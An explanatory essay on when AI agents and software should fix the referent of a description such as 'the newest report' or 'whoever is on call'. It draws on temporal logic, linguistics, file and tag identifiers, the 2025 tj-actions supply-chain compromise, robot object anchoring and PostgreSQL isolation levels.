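Under the first formula, the bodyguard stays with Williams after he leaves office, while under the second, the bodyguard moves to his successor. "Keep the result true throughout" therefore has two readings, and the table above shows only the second.

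Other formal languages separate things from descriptions in much the same way. *Temporal logic with predicate abstraction* has constants whose reference depends on the moment, and a device that fixes a value as the assignment operator does. Occhipinti Liberman, Achen and Rendsvig (2019), in *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning*, let a constant's reference vary between possible situations but keep variables fixed. A planner using their language can be unsure whom a name refers to while tracking one individual across the situations it considers.

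An agent that can only look descriptions up cannot express early binding. A proof in *De Re and De Dicto Knowledge in Egocentric Setting* (Naumov and Ovchinnikova, 2023) suggests why. The paper defines a de re operator, for knowing something about the particular thing a name stands for, and a de dicto operator, for knowing something about whatever the name stands for. The de dicto operator can be defined from the de re operator and an operator that looks up the name in the current situation, but the de re operator cannot be defined from the de dicto operator and the lookup. In the 09:00 case, an agent that stores Ana's account number can also look up the rota again, but an agent that only asks "who is on call?" can no longer identify Ana by 09:02. The paper also notes that writers use "de re" and "de dicto" inconsistently, sometimes only for the order of quantifiers.

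The freeze quantifier, a device from the logic of real-time systems, stores a time instead of a thing. Alur and Henzinger, in *A Really Temporal Logic* (1994), introduced it to state deadlines. Their example is a system that must answer every request within 10 units of time:

□x.(p → ◇y.(q ∧ y ≤ x + 10))

Here □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". Whenever a request p occurs, x stores its time, and a response q must follow at some time y no more than 10 units after x. *Satisfiability Checking of Multi-Variable TPTL with Unilateral Intervals Is PSPACE-Complete* (2023), a more recent paper on the same logic, also describes freeze quantifiers as storing the current time stamp.

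A stored time is enough to recover the thing if the description can take a time. Alur and Henzinger's logic has no terms for people or reports, but Indrzejczak and Zawidzki's has operators for binding both times and things. With these, early binding can take the following form, where ↓s stores the present time in s:

↓s eventually [x := the person on call at s] Send(x)

When the agent acts, it looks up who was on call at the stored time. In the logic, this is equivalent to [x := p] eventually Send(x), because the facts about 09:00 never change. However, the records of those facts can change. If the rota keeps only the current shift, a stored time is useless at 09:04, while a stored account number still reaches Ana. If someone corrects the rota at 09:03 to show that Ben had been on call since 08:00, the stored time leads to Ben and the stored account number leads to Ana. An agent should therefore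 store the time if it has to respect corrections, and the account number if it has to stay with the same person. Storing both would let it notice when they disagree.

Storing values also makes specifications harder to check by machine. *On the freeze quantifier in Constraint LTL*, by Demri, Lazić and Nowak, studies a version of the freeze quantifier that stores the value of any variable. One of its examples is the rule that once a program frees a memory location, it must not use that location until it has allocated it again. The formula for this rule stores the location when the program frees it and compares later uses with the stored value.

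If there are infinitely many possible values, no algorithm can decide for every formula in this language whether some sequence of events would make it true, even if formulas can only test whether values are equal. Alur and Henzinger's logic avoids the problem because it stores only times, which never go backwards, and counts them in whole units. Artale and Mazzullo (2023), in *Non-Rigid Designators in Epistemic and Temporal Free Description Logics (Extended Version)*, prove a similar undecidability result for a language with descriptions that vary over time. These results limit tools that check a specification against everything that could happen. If there are only finitely many values, as with the staff on a rota, Demri and colleagues' problem is decidable. Anyone judging a single finished run only has to compare the actual recipient with the stored one.

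### When the order is about the role

The four readings all pick a value of d and act on it, but some sentences are about the function itself. The linguist Barbara Partee observed that "the temperature is ninety" and "the temperature is rising" do not together imply that ninety is rising. Löbner's *The Partee Paradox. Rising Temperatures and Numbers* explains this by saying that "rising" describes how a function's value changes over time, while "ninety" gives only its value at one moment.

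Orders can have the same feature. "Tell me when the person on call changes" is about p, and if an agent binds it early, it ends up watching for a change in Ana. "Raise the price by ten" needs the function at two moments, since the later price depends on the earlier one:

[x := d] eventually [y := d] y = x + 10

Löbner describes a closely related case in phrases such as "know the price", which means knowing what the price is. "Check the price" likewise means checking what the price is, so the agent has to report a value, and that value is informative only with a time attached.

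Some phrases can concern either a role or whatever currently fills it. "Update the newest report" could mean editing report A, which is now the newest, or writing a newer report to take its place. Linguists disagree about where this difference comes from. In the tradition of the logician Richard Montague, nouns such as "temperature" can denote functions from a moment to whatever fills the role then, known as individual concepts. Peter Lasersohn derives these functions from the way the parts of a description combine. Schwager, in *Reconsidering Individual Concepts*, rejects both accounts and argues that individual concepts enter at the interface with pragmatics, the use of language in context. If Schwager is right, an agent cannot expect to determine from word meanings and grammar alone whether an order concerns a role or its present holder.

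Anil Gupta's variant of Partee's argument, which adds "necessarily" to the statement of identity, is a problem for Montague's analysis. *The temperature paradox and temporal interpretation* traces the difference between the two arguments to the times their premises concern. Two temperatures that are equal at every moment must rise together, but if they are equal only at noon, one can rise while the other falls. So an agent that finds that two descriptions have the same value at 09:01 has learned very little about whether they will agree at 09:04.

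### A jacket like Malte's

The scope account also allows a description in a sentence about wanting only two positions, outside the want or inside it. In 1970 the linguist Janet Dean Fodor described a case that fits neither. Pross illustrates it in *Fodor's puzzle and the semantics of attitude reports* with the sentence "Adrian wants to buy a jacket like Malte's". Adrian has decided what kind of jacket to buy but doesn't know that Malte's is of that kind.

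The sentence seems true. It isn't true de re, because Adrian has no particular jacket in mind. It isn't true de dicto either, because being like Malte's isn't part of what Adrian wants. A third reading seems to place "a jacket" inside the want and "like Malte's" outside it.

Pross reviews three attempts to capture the reading and gives a scenario for each:

- Romoli and Sudo propose that there is a set of jackets like Malte's and Adrian wants one of them. This goes wrong if Adrian wants only a jacket that is on sale, since the set then includes jackets he would refuse.
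- Von Fintel and Heim look for jackets like Malte's in the actual world, but place the buying in the situations Adrian wants. This goes wrong if the jackets have sold out and the manufacturer hasn't made any more.
- In work from 2009, Schwager treats the desire as being about a property, such as being a green Burberry jacket. A speaker may replace it with another property, such as being like Malte's, if everything with the first also has the second in the relevant situations.

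Pross argues that none of these covers every version of the case, and that the puzzle contains several distinct readings.

A similar split can arise over time. At noon a customer says, "Buy me a jacket like the one on the shop dummy." The dummy is wearing a green jacket, and at 12:05 the staff dress it in a blue one. The customer has no particular jacket in mind, so the agent has no purchase to fix at noon. If it leaves the whole description until 12:10, though, it will buy a blue jacket. To get a green one, it has to bind the inner description early and the outer one late:

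[x := the jacket on the dummy] eventually the agent buys a jacket like x

The comparison is only an analogy. Pross thinks it hasty to assume that puzzles about tensed sentences are the same type as Fodor's, and points out that "like" can compare objects or properties in several ways. Still, the dummy case shows that a description can't always be evaluated early or late as a whole, because one part may need to be evaluated early and another late.

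### Does grammar ever fix the time?

The linguist Mürvet Enç showed that the tense of a verb need not fix the time of a noun in the same statement. "Every fugitive is now in jail" can be true, although people in jail are no longer fugitives. Even though the verb is in the present tense, "fugitive" describes them at an earlier time that the context supplies.

Renate Musan later found limits to this freedom. "Many fugitives are in jail" is acceptable, but "there are many fugitives in jail" sounds like a contradiction, because after "there are" the noun has to apply at the time the verb refers to. Definite phrases such as "the newest report" don't have this restriction, so grammar doesn't settle the time for the kind of phrase that causes the difficulty at 09:04.

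Orders mark tense even less than statements do. Graff notes that the infinitive in "Harry wants to meet the mayor" is tenseless, and finds it mysterious where the hidden FUTURE operator could come from. English orders also use a bare verb form, such as "send", "follow" or "bring". An order to send the newest report has to be carried out after it is given, but that doesn't determine when the report has to be the newest.

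Still, grammar and word meaning rule out some readings. "Thank whoever answered the phone" requires an earlier call, while "thank whoever answers the phone" normally refers to a future one. Nobody fits the description in "appoint the next treasurer" until the appointment takes effect or the term begins. An explicit phrase can also fix the time, as in "whoever is on call when you send it". Without such a phrase, "whoever is on call" allows either reading, because being on call is a state that can hold both when the manager speaks and when the agent acts.

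The verb also affects when the description is evaluated. "Note down the car in front" takes a few seconds to carry out, so usually only one car is in question. "Follow the car in front" takes longer, and the car may turn off and another may take its place. Most drivers would stay with the original car, which is early binding, written [x := d] always Follow(x). "Keep two seconds behind the car in front" also describes a lasting action, but it applies to whichever car is in front at each moment, written always [x := d] Keep-behind(x). The ordinary readings of these last two instructions put the operators in opposite orders, even though the instructions have the same object and nearly the same grammar.

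The purpose of an instruction can reverse even these preferences. A steward in a ferry queue who says "follow the car in front" wants each driver to follow whatever car is ahead, including one that has just merged from another lane. "Note down the car in front" can refer to different cars depending only on why it is said. If the car has just hit a cyclist, the instruction can refer to the car that was in front when a witness shouted. If the driver and passenger are counting traffic, it can refer to the car that is in front once the passenger has found a pen.

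This evidence shows that the time can vary, but it does not show that the order is ambiguous. Graff argues that theorists often conclude that a sentence has several meanings because several states of affairs would make it true. "Ina is taller than Mara" is true whether Ina is one inch taller or two, but nobody thinks it has a separate meaning for each. If "send it to whoever is on call" merely leaves the time open, sending it to Ana at 09:04 and sending it to Ben both carry out the order, whereas if the order is ambiguous, only one of them does.

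Graff tests for ambiguity by asking whether a speaker could truthfully deny the sentence on one reading while the other reading holds. An order cannot be true or false, but a comparable test is whether the speaker could fairly say, "That isn't what I told you to do." After a delivery to Ana at 09:04, a manager could reasonably complain that she wasn't on call. The witness could also complain that the passenger noted down the wrong car, even though that car was in front when the passenger wrote. Such complaints suggest that each order, in its context, had a definite time and did not leave the agent free to choose one.

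However, the complaints may be more about what the speaker wanted than what the words required. Graff observes that "David wants to catch a fish" can be true even if David would get nothing he wants from catching a scrawny, diseased guppy. His desire is more specific than the sentence that reports it. Likewise, a manager who asks for "the newest report" may want the one that is newest when Ben opens the message, without saying so.

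## How a system keeps hold of a target: names, handles, positions and descriptions

An agent binds early to protect its target from later changes. It looks up "the newest report" at 09:01, finds report A, and stores an identifier to use at 09:04. But a tool has to look up that identifier at 09:04, and by then it may refer to something else. A file path refers to whatever file is at that path at the time of lookup, a version tag (the label a software project puts on a release) to whichever release then carries it, and a screen coordinate to whatever then appears at that point.

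Let i be the identifier the agent stored at 09:01, and let L(i, t) be the thing a system finds under i at time t. An agent that binds late acts on r(09:04). One that binds early acts on L(i, 09:04), which is report A only if the lookup gives the same result as before:

L(i, 09:04) = L(i, 09:01)

If the team saves every report as latest.pdf and i is that path, the equation is false after 09:03. The agent has kept the words of a description, and a different report now fits it.

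Identifiers differ in how easily something else can come to fit them. A content hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. "The file with this hash" is a description, but in practice no file with different contents will fit it. Kripke noted that some ordinary descriptions are rigid for a similar reason. "The smallest prime", for example, stands for the number two in every possible situation.

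| Stored identifier | What it amounts to | Still works if | Fails or misleads if |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | The file now at this path | Someone edits the file | Someone moves it or saves another in its place |
| Open file handle | The file this program opened | Someone renames or deletes the file | The program stops, or someone overwrites the contents |
| Version tag | The release now carrying this tag | The project adds releases under other tags | Someone moves or deletes the tag |
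| Content hash | Whatever has exactly these contents | Someone renames or copies the file | Someone corrects one character, or no copy survives |
| Natural key, such as an email address | Whoever has this address now | The person changes jobs within the firm | The address changes or passes to someone else |
| Surrogate key, such as an account number | Whoever this record now describes | The person's name and address change | Staff re-create the record or reuse it |
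| Screen coordinate | Whatever appears here | The page's code changes but its layout doesn't | The page scrolls or rearranges |
| Stored page element | This object in the browser's model of the page | The object moves on the screen | The page's code replaces or reuses it |
| Locator | Whatever matches this search now | The page's code rebuilds the button | Something else comes to match |

### Files and records

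When a program opens a file, the operating system gives it a handle, a number that refers to the open file rather than to its path. On Linux and similar systems, the handle still works if someone renames or deletes the file, because the system keeps the contents until every program using the file has closed it.

Suppose an agent opens latest.pdf at 09:01 and keeps it open. What it reads at 09:04 depends on how the colleague's software saves report B. Some programs write a separate file and then rename it over the old one, so the handle still leads to report A. Others write the new contents into the existing file, so the handle and the path both lead to report B. The colleague clicks "save" in either case and probably doesn't know which method the software used.

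A handle is also useless outside the program that holds it. The agent can't send one in an email or use it after a restart. To keep report A for longer, the agent can make a copy, but the copy won't include any later corrections to the original.

Database designers face a similar choice between two kinds of key. A natural key is a fact about a person or thing that happens to be unique, such as an email address. A surrogate key is a number that the database assigns and that has no meaning outside it. If Ana's email address includes her surname and she changes her name, the old address may stop working. If the company later gives that address to another Ana, messages meant for the first will reach the wrong person. The first Ana's account number, a surrogate key, stays the same in both cases.

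The account number can also fail to identify the right person. If someone deletes Ana's record and imports it again, she may get a new number, and some databases can reuse a deleted record's number for a later one. The number also identifies a record, and only indirectly a person. Suppose the team keeps a single "duty engineer" account and changes the name and phone number in it at each handover. The account number then refers to whoever is on call, so an agent that stores it at 09:01 as an early-bound identifier for Ana will reach Ben at 09:04.

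### Buttons that move

Items change position more often on web pages than in filing systems. Suppose an airline's page lists flights with the cheapest first and a "Book" button beside each. An agent decides to book the flight at the top, but before it clicks, the fares refresh and another flight moves to the top.

If the agent stored the button's screen coordinates, it books the other flight. It gets no error, because the click landed on a working button.

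Selenium, a widely used tool for controlling browsers, can instead store a reference to the button's element, the object that represents it in the browser's model of the page. The result then depends on how the page updates:

- If the page's code moves the element down the list with its flight, the reference still leads to the right button.
- If the code discards the element and builds an identical one, the next use of the reference produces a "stale element" error. A person looking at the screen would say that the button was still there.
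- If the code keeps the row and writes another flight's details into it, the reference remains valid and the agent books the wrong flight.

The stale element error is safer than a wrong booking, but it is weak evidence about whether the flight has changed. It can occur when the flight is still the same, and the flight can change without triggering it.

Playwright, another browser tool, mainly uses locators. A locator stores a search, such as "the Book button in the row for flight 1351", and repeats it for each action, so it still works when the page rebuilds its buttons. By default, Playwright reports an error if an action needs one element and the search finds several.

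Locators bind late, but their search criteria determine which button they find. A locator for "the first Book button" finds the button for whichever flight is at the top of the list, while one that includes the flight number finds the button for that flight even if the list is reordered. An agent can therefore bind the flight early and the button late, which is usually what a traveller would want. This works only if the flight number identifies a single flight on the page, so the locator would also need the date if the list covered several days.

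### When a value changes back

A program can guard against change by storing a value and checking, just before it acts, that the value is still the same. The check wrongly passes if the value has changed from A to B and back to A. Programmers call this the ABA problem.

A system can mistake a new item for its original target when both fit the same description. This mistake is best known from programs in which several processes share memory. One process records that the first item in a list is at address A. Before it acts, other processes remove that item, free its memory and put a new first item at the same address. The first process finds A again, treats the list as unchanged, and can damage it with an update. The address works as a description, "the item now stored here", so it can come to refer to a different item.

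The same thing can happen in an office. At 10:00, an agent reads a customer's complaint, whose status is "open", and prepares a refund. At 10:01, a colleague pays the refund and closes the complaint. At 10:02, the customer reopens it to ask about a delivery. At 10:03, the agent checks that the status is still "open" and pays the refund again. The agent needed to know that the complaint had stayed open throughout, but it compared only the statuses at 10:00 and 10:03.

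The usual remedy is a counter that goes up with every change and never goes down. The complaint might be "open, version 7" at 10:00 and "open, version 9" at 10:03, so the agent would notice the difference. Similarly, some network file systems attach a generation number to each file's internal number, so that an old handle doesn't lead to a new file that reuses the internal number. Databases can re-check rows in a similar way.

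A counter also goes up when someone corrects a spelling mistake, so the agent still has to find out whether the change matters. Sometimes a change that is later reversed doesn't matter. If Ana hands over to Ben at 09:02 and takes the shift back at 09:03, she is the right recipient for a message to whoever is on call at 09:04. The handover would matter if the message assumed that she knew about an alarm at 09:02.

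### Moved tags and the tj-actions compromise

Software projects choose between a firm and a flexible identifier whenever they use someone else's code. In Git, the system most programmers use to record versions of their code, each recorded state is a commit. A commit has a hash computed from its files and history. It may also have a tag such as "v44", which is easier to read, but the code's maintainers can move the tag to a different commit.

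On the code-hosting site GitHub, projects can run automated jobs called workflows, which can use ready-made components called actions. In March 2025, attackers moved the version tags of a popular action, tj-actions/changed-files, to malicious code. Workflows that named the action by tag ran this code the next time they started, even though nobody had edited them.

The code exposed passwords and other secrets in the workflows' logs, some of which were public. *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists access keys, GitHub tokens and private encryption keys among the secrets at risk. More than 23,000 code repositories used the action, according to OSV's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws. All of these projects were at risk, but any whose workflow didn't run while the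 tags were wrong leaked nothing.

A workflow that already named an earlier, sound commit by its hash kept running that code. Few projects had this protection. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) examined 382 workflows and found that 93.7 percent named at least one action by tag and only 6.3 percent named at least one by hash.

A tag's past stability did not protect it either. Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2026), in *Mutating the "Immutable"*, examined successive archived states of a copy of the action's repository. On 14 March, 346 of its tags moved to the same malicious commit, and 340 of those had pointed to the same commit for at least 148 days before that.

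Semgrep's *Popular GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files is compromised* (2025) reports that the project's maintainers soon moved the tags off the malicious commit. According to OSV, workflows that used tags then needed no changes, though their users still had to replace any exposed secrets. Anyone whose workflow named the malicious commit by its hash had to change it. A developer could have ended up with that hash by looking up a tag during the attack and storing the result. An agent that binds a target early keeps whatever it found, even if that was wrong or malicious.

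GitHub's documentation for CodeQL, its code-checking tool, recommends full hashes but also advises users to check that a hash comes from the action's own repository and not from someone else's copy. This check is needed because a hash guarantees that the code is the same each time without showing whether the right people wrote it.

The repair also shows how the ABA problem can arise with tags. If a team had checked a tag's target on 13 March and again on 17 March, after the maintainers had restored it to its original commit, the team would have found no change, even if its workflow had run the malicious code in between. CISA asked organisations to look for projects that had used the action at any time from 12 March to midday on 15 March, which they could not determine by checking the current tags.

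Most tag changes are not attacks. Rapaport and colleagues searched an archive of public code covering 2016 to 2025 and found 626,008 moved tags and about 9.5 million deleted ones. Of the moved tags, 68 percent led to different source files. Only 0.41 percent of the repositories they could compare had any altered tag. A deleted tag usually causes a visible failure, but users may not notice a moved tag because it still works.

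Some of these moves are deliberate and made for convenience. GitHub's guidance has encouraged maintainers of actions to move a tag such as "v4" each time they publish a new version 4 release, while its security guidance tells users to name actions by hash. The maintainers intend "v4" to mean the latest release in the series, which is late binding, but some users take it to mean the release they tested, as if it were bound early.

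A system can store both a tag and a hash, and check that the code under the tag still matches the hash. Nixpkgs, a large collection of software packages, records where to find each package's source code and the code's expected hash. Rapaport and colleagues found 32 packages that named an altered tag. When they switched off the collection's stored copies of source code, seven of the 32 packages failed to build, four because the tag was gone and three because the code no longer matched the hash. Without the hash check, those three would have been built from different code without warning.

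### Following a role or keeping a description

The problem is harder for robots, because the objects around them seldom carry identifiers. Planning programs of the 1970s and 1980s often didn't account for this. A plan might include the step PUT-ON(A,B), and the robot would have to work out which blocks A and B were. Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, pointed out that this would be easy if every object had a bar code, but luggage in airports and cars in car parks often take work to tell apart.

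Agre and Chapman's program Pengi played a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking blocks of ice at them. Pengi represented things by their relation to itself and to what it was doing, with labels such as "the-bee-I-am-chasing". Agre and Chapman contrasted this label, which could refer to different bees at different times, with a conventional symbol such as BEE-34, which would always refer to the same bee. They called Pengi's kind of representation deictic, after the linguists' term for words such as "I" and "here", whose reference depends on who is speaking and where.

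This suits the game, since the penguin can treat all bees alike and the program doesn't have to recognise individuals. But if Pengi started tracking a neighbouring bee by mistake, the role alone would not reveal the change, which would be a serious fault in a program told to catch a particular bee. Office software has similar roles. An agent told to "close the current tab" will close a different tab if another has just come to the front.

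The role also differs from "whoever is on call" because it depends on the agent's activity. A bee becomes the-bee-I-am-chasing only if Pengi chases it, whereas Ben can take over a shift without the agent doing anything.

Fitzgerald and Firby (1996), in *Item Descriptions Add Value to Plans*, argued that a robot should keep the description it was given as well as its beliefs about particular objects. Their example is a robot told to paint all the green fuel drums red. If it begins by listing the drums it believes to be green, it may leave out a green drum whose colour it doesn't yet know, or keep a drum on the list after another robot has painted it red. If it still has the description "green fuel drum", it can check each drum on arrival.

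They called such a stored description an item description. It records what the robot is looking for, and the robot can compare it with what its sensors detect and what it remembers about each object. They advised, "treat your representations lightly", because representations go out of date as the world changes.

Their first design was hard to use. It had separate formats for descriptions and for facts about objects, so every plan had to check which one it had received and often contained near-identical steps for each. They went back to a single format but kept the idea that a robot should remember a request in general terms and not commit too early to particular objects. They left open when it should commit, since repeated checking takes effort and early commitment loses information. They also had no general rule for deciding when two descriptions refer to the same object. A robot that remembers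 a red drum and now sees something red and drum-like may be looking at the same drum or a second one.

Silvia Coradeschi and Alessandro Saffiotti studied this matching problem in the early 2000s under the name of anchoring. An anchor links a symbol in the robot's plan, such as cup-1, to what the robot's sensors detect, and stores an up-to-date estimate of the object's properties. The robot maintains the link with three operations:

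- Find looks for an object that fits the description and creates the anchor.
- Track updates the anchor while the object stays in view.
- Reacquire looks for the object again after the robot has lost sight of it, using a prediction of where it should be and how it should look.

Suppose a robot finds a red cup at the left of a table, labels it cup-1, and turns away to open a cupboard. While it is turned away, someone puts a second red cup at the right of the table. If the robot then needs to find "a red cup", it can choose either. If it needs to reacquire cup-1, it should choose the one on the left, because cup-1 was there and the robot has no reason to think it moved. The robot is still relying on a description, though a more specific one than the original order gave, because it now includes the cup's position. It would therefore choose wrongly if someone had swapped the two cups.

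### Goals stated by properties

Kaelbling, LaGrassa and Lozano-Pérez (2021), in *Specifying and achieving goals in open uncertain robot-manipulation domains*, combined a description with an anchor in one planning system. They considered Coradeschi and Saffiotti's work the closest in spirit to their own, but noted that it could not handle plans involving objects still unknown to the robot.

In one robotic system, a person states a goal by describing the properties of the objects involved, such as having a heavy green can on the desk. The robot gives each object it detects an internal label, such as o2. It can search for a heavy green can, but it can't pick one up until it knows which object that is. The system therefore requires a rigid designator, here the internal label, before the robot performs any operation on an object.

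The robot is never certain that an object fits. It estimates the probability by multiplying the probabilities of the separate properties, on the assumption that they are independent:

P(o2 fits) = P(o2 is a can) × P(o2 is green) × P(o2 is heavy)

In their worked example, the robot believes that o2 is probably a green can but doesn't know its weight. It picks o2 up and finds it weighs 100 grams, less than the 400 needed to count as "heavy". It gives up its plan for o2, searches a part of the room it hasn't seen, and finds another green can, o4, which weighs 500 grams, so it puts o4 on the desk. The team also ran the system on a real robot with two oil bottles, one nearly full and one nearly empty. In one run, the robot lifted the lighter bottle first, rejected it and moved the other.

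In this example, the robot needs the label to grip a particular can and the description to detect that it has gripped the wrong one. An agent that stored only Ana's account number would have a label but no description.

Kaelbling and colleagues' system handles only indefinite descriptions, such as "a heavy green can", which any matching object satisfies. They acknowledge that it doesn't cover definite descriptions, which they consider important. A definite description such as "the newest report" is harder to handle because the agent also has to establish that no other report is newer.

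Even the internal labels depend on a rule for recognising objects. The robot labelled the second can o4 because the can was far enough from every object the robot had already recorded. If someone had put the can exactly where the robot last saw o2, the robot might have identified it as o2. So a label can be rigid within a program's reasoning even though its link to the physical world depends on position.

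### Deciding when to commit

An agent that explores its surroundings one step at a time also has to decide when it has seen enough to identify its target. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. An instruction might ask for a "novel" when the simulation calls the object a "book". When the agent sees a book, it has to decide whether the user means that book or an object labelled "novel" that it hasn't seen yet, perhaps in a drawer.

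Small language models trained for the simulation took the target in over 90 percent of the steps in which they could see it when the instruction used its original name, but in only 20 to 56 percent when it used a synonym. Not knowing the synonyms doesn't explain the difference, because the models with 7 billion parameters matched synonyms to the right names nearly 80 percent of the time when the researchers gave them a complete list of object names.

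Kim and colleagues' remedy, BINDIntent, decides at each step whether to replace the user's phrase with the name of an object the agent has seen:

1. It finds the name closest in meaning to the phrase.
2. From the distances between the phrase and the names seen so far, it estimates p, the probability that an unseen object would be a worse match.
3. It counts the places the agent has yet to look inside, k, and treats each as one chance of finding a better match. The probability that the present match will remain the best is then P = pᵏ.
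4. It makes the total probability of having bound the phrase by now equal to the highest value P has reached.

Suppose p is 0.9. P is then about 0.35 with ten places left to search and 0.81 with two left. If P rises from 0.35 to 0.81 in one step and the phrase is still unbound, BINDIntent binds it at that step with probability (0.81 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or about 0.71.

BINDIntent raised one 7-billion-parameter model's success on instructions with synonyms from 12.1 to 57.6 percent. Waiting before binding a phrase to an object was important. When the researchers bound each phrase immediately to the closest object seen so far, the model's success on instructions that kept the original object names fell from 89.2 to 62.5 percent. With BINDIntent, it was 88.9 percent.

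BINDIntent binds a phrase to a label rather than to an individual object. It replaces "novel" with "book", for example, and if there are two books the agent still has to choose one. Once BINDIntent has bound a phrase, it replaces that phrase at every later step with whichever label is then closest, so "novel" could become "book" and later change if a better match turns up.

The simulation tests gradual discovery, not change. A book that matches now will still match later, so the only downside of waiting is delay. In the 09:00 case, waiting also risks the report or recipient changing. The formula has no term for this risk, and an agent in a changing office would need one.

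### When is a changed thing still the same thing?

All these methods assume that there is a fact about whether the agent still has its original target. Suppose a colleague corrects one figure in report A at 09:03. The report keeps its path and its number in the document system, but its content hash changes. If the colleague instead deletes report A and saves an unrelated report under the old name, the path is again the same and the hash is different. The document number may or may not change, depending on whether the system records the unrelated report as a new document or as a new version of the old one.

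The philosopher Peter Geach argued that saying one thing is "the same" as another is incomplete unless we say the same what. On this view, the corrected file can be the same document as report A but a different text. Critics such as David Wiggins reply that if one thing is identical to another, they are the same under every heading that applies to them. They would say that there were always two things, a document that can change and a text that can't. The agent can leave this dispute open, because on either view it has to determine whether the instruction was about the document or the text. A document number is a good way to keep track of the document, and a hash is a good way to identify the text.

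Moved tags raise the same question. In 30 percent of the moves that Rapaport and colleagues found, the source files were identical and only the commit's record had changed, for example its date, author or message. The target is then the same for someone who wants to build the program, but different for someone investigating who wrote it. A check on the commit's hash would report a change in both cases.

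The purpose of a task can often decide what counts as the same thing. Suppose a team rewrites a risk report one paragraph at a time until none of the original sentences remain. An agent told to keep the risk report up to date is dealing with the same report throughout. But if the agent was told to send a regulator the report the board approved, the document stopped being the right one at the first substantive change, even though its path and document number stayed the same.

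The purpose of an instruction can also show which edits matter when an identifier can't. Suppose a manager approves the wording of an offer at 09:00 and tells an agent to send it to a client. If a colleague removes a stray comma at 09:03, the manager would probably still want the agent to send it. If the colleague changes the price, the manager would want to see it again. Both edits change the file's hash but not its path. If the manager had instead asked the agent to send "our current offer", they might want the offer sent with the new price without reviewing it again.

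## What databases do when rows change during a command

Commands to a database usually pick out their targets by description. In SQL, the language most databases use, `DELETE FROM website WHERE hits = 10` removes every row of the table "website" whose "hits" value is 10. The `WHERE` clause is the description, and the matching rows are its satisfiers. Other programs may be changing the same table, so a row can start or stop matching while the command runs. Database designers have therefore had to specify exactly which rows the command affects.

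### Transactions and snapshots

A transaction is a group of commands that takes effect as a whole or not at all. A bank transfer needs one because it debits one account and credits another, and between the two steps the bank's total is wrong. *The Notions of Consistency and Predicate Locks in a Database System* (Eswaran, Gray and colleagues, 1976) assumes that each transaction, run alone, starts and ends with data that obey the database's rules, even if it breaks them along the way. If a transaction succeeds, it commits, which makes its changes visible to other transactions. If it fails, the database rolls it back by undoing its changes.

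Databases interleave transactions because running them one at a time would be slow. Interleaved transactions can interfere with each other, so databases let the programmer choose an isolation level, which determines how much other transactions can affect a given one. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, builds its levels on snapshots. *Transaction Isolation*, a chapter of its manual, describes three levels that differ in practice.

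| Level | When the database takes the snapshot | What happens if another transaction has changed a target row |
|---|---|---|
| Read Committed (the default) | At the start of each command | Wait for that transaction to finish, then recheck the row |
| Repeatable Read | At the transaction's first command | Wait, then abort if that transaction commits its change |
| Serializable | At the transaction's first command | The same, with further checks for conflicts |

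Under Read Committed, a transaction that runs the same search twice can get different answers, because each search uses its own snapshot. Under the other two levels, it gets the same answer both times, apart from any changes it made itself.

### A row equal to 10, before and after

The manual's example has a table with two rows. Call them a, which holds 9, and b, which holds 10. One session adds 1 to each row, while another session deletes the row equal to 10. Under Read Committed, the following happens:

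1. Session 1 adds 1 to both rows but does not commit. Everyone else still sees 9 and 10.
2. Session 2 starts its deletion. Its snapshot shows 9 and 10, so it passes over a and selects b.
3. Session 2 finds that session 1 has an uncommitted change to b, and waits.
4. Session 1 commits. Row a now holds 10 and row b holds 11.
5. Session 2 rereads b, finds 11, and leaves it alone because it no longer matches.
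6. Session 2 does not go back to a, so it finishes without deleting anything or raising an error.

Exactly one row equals 10 in the committed data at every moment, first b and then a. The deletion misses both because PostgreSQL picks its candidates at one time and retests them at another. If D(t) is the set of rows that fit the description at time t, the command affects only the rows that fit at both times:

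D(t₁) ∩ D(t₂) = {b} ∩ {a} = ∅

Both rows remain, holding 10 and 11, which could not happen if the two sessions had run one after the other in either order. If the deletion had run first, it would have removed b, and the addition would have left one row holding 10. If the addition had run first, the deletion would have removed a and left one row holding 11.

An office agent can make the same mistake. Suppose it finds at 09:01 that Ana is on call, sees at 09:04 that she no longer is, and reports that there is nobody to message. Ben has been on call since 09:02, but the agent only rechecked Ana instead of repeating the search.

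### Why PostgreSQL does this

The rule works well when the description fits the same row throughout. If two transactions each add 100 to account 12345, the one that waits correctly starts from the new balance. PostgreSQL's documentation describes this isolation level as unsuitable for complex search conditions but "just right for simpler cases".

Its developers argued about the rule in 2009. Davis (2009), in *More FOR UPDATE/FOR SHARE problems*, posted a case with six rows, of which rows 1, 2 and 3 held the value 10. Another session changed row 3 so that it stopped matching and row 4 so that it started to. A search for 10 that also locked the rows it found returned only rows 1 and 2, which Davis called "a snapshot of the table that never existed". He listed three things a database could do after waiting for a changed row:

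- It could take a new snapshot and run the whole search again.
- It could carry on with the old snapshot, in which case two commands that each add 1 to a value of 5 might both write 6, when the answer should be 7.
- It could look up the latest version of the rows it had already found, and act on those that still match. PostgreSQL does this.

Tom Lane, another developer, replied that this kind of search was meant to return the latest available rows. Kevin Grittner thought it would be hard to call the behaviour a feature. The discussion ended when Bruce Momjian added the example of 9 and 10 to the manual.

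The rule can also hide a row that someone deletes and re-creates. Wahl (2017), in *SELECT FOR UPDATE violates READ COMMITTED isolation?*, described a table with one row. One transaction deleted the row and inserted an identical one before committing. A locking search that started after the deletion but before the commit waited, then returned nothing, although no transaction had ever committed an empty table. The search found nothing because the old row was gone and the replacement had not existed when the search began. David Johnston replied that this was the tradeoff for not having to deal with errors and retries.

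If a row that a command found has changed since the command's snapshot, CockroachDB runs the command again on a new snapshot. Its maker, Cockroach Labs, compares this with PostgreSQL's behavior using the example of a basketball league in which every player on a team must have the same skill level. An administrator promotes all the Gophers to level AA while another command swaps one Gopher for a player from the Dolphins. PostgreSQL promotes the two Gophers who stayed and leaves the newcomer at level A. CockroachDB promotes the newcomer as well.

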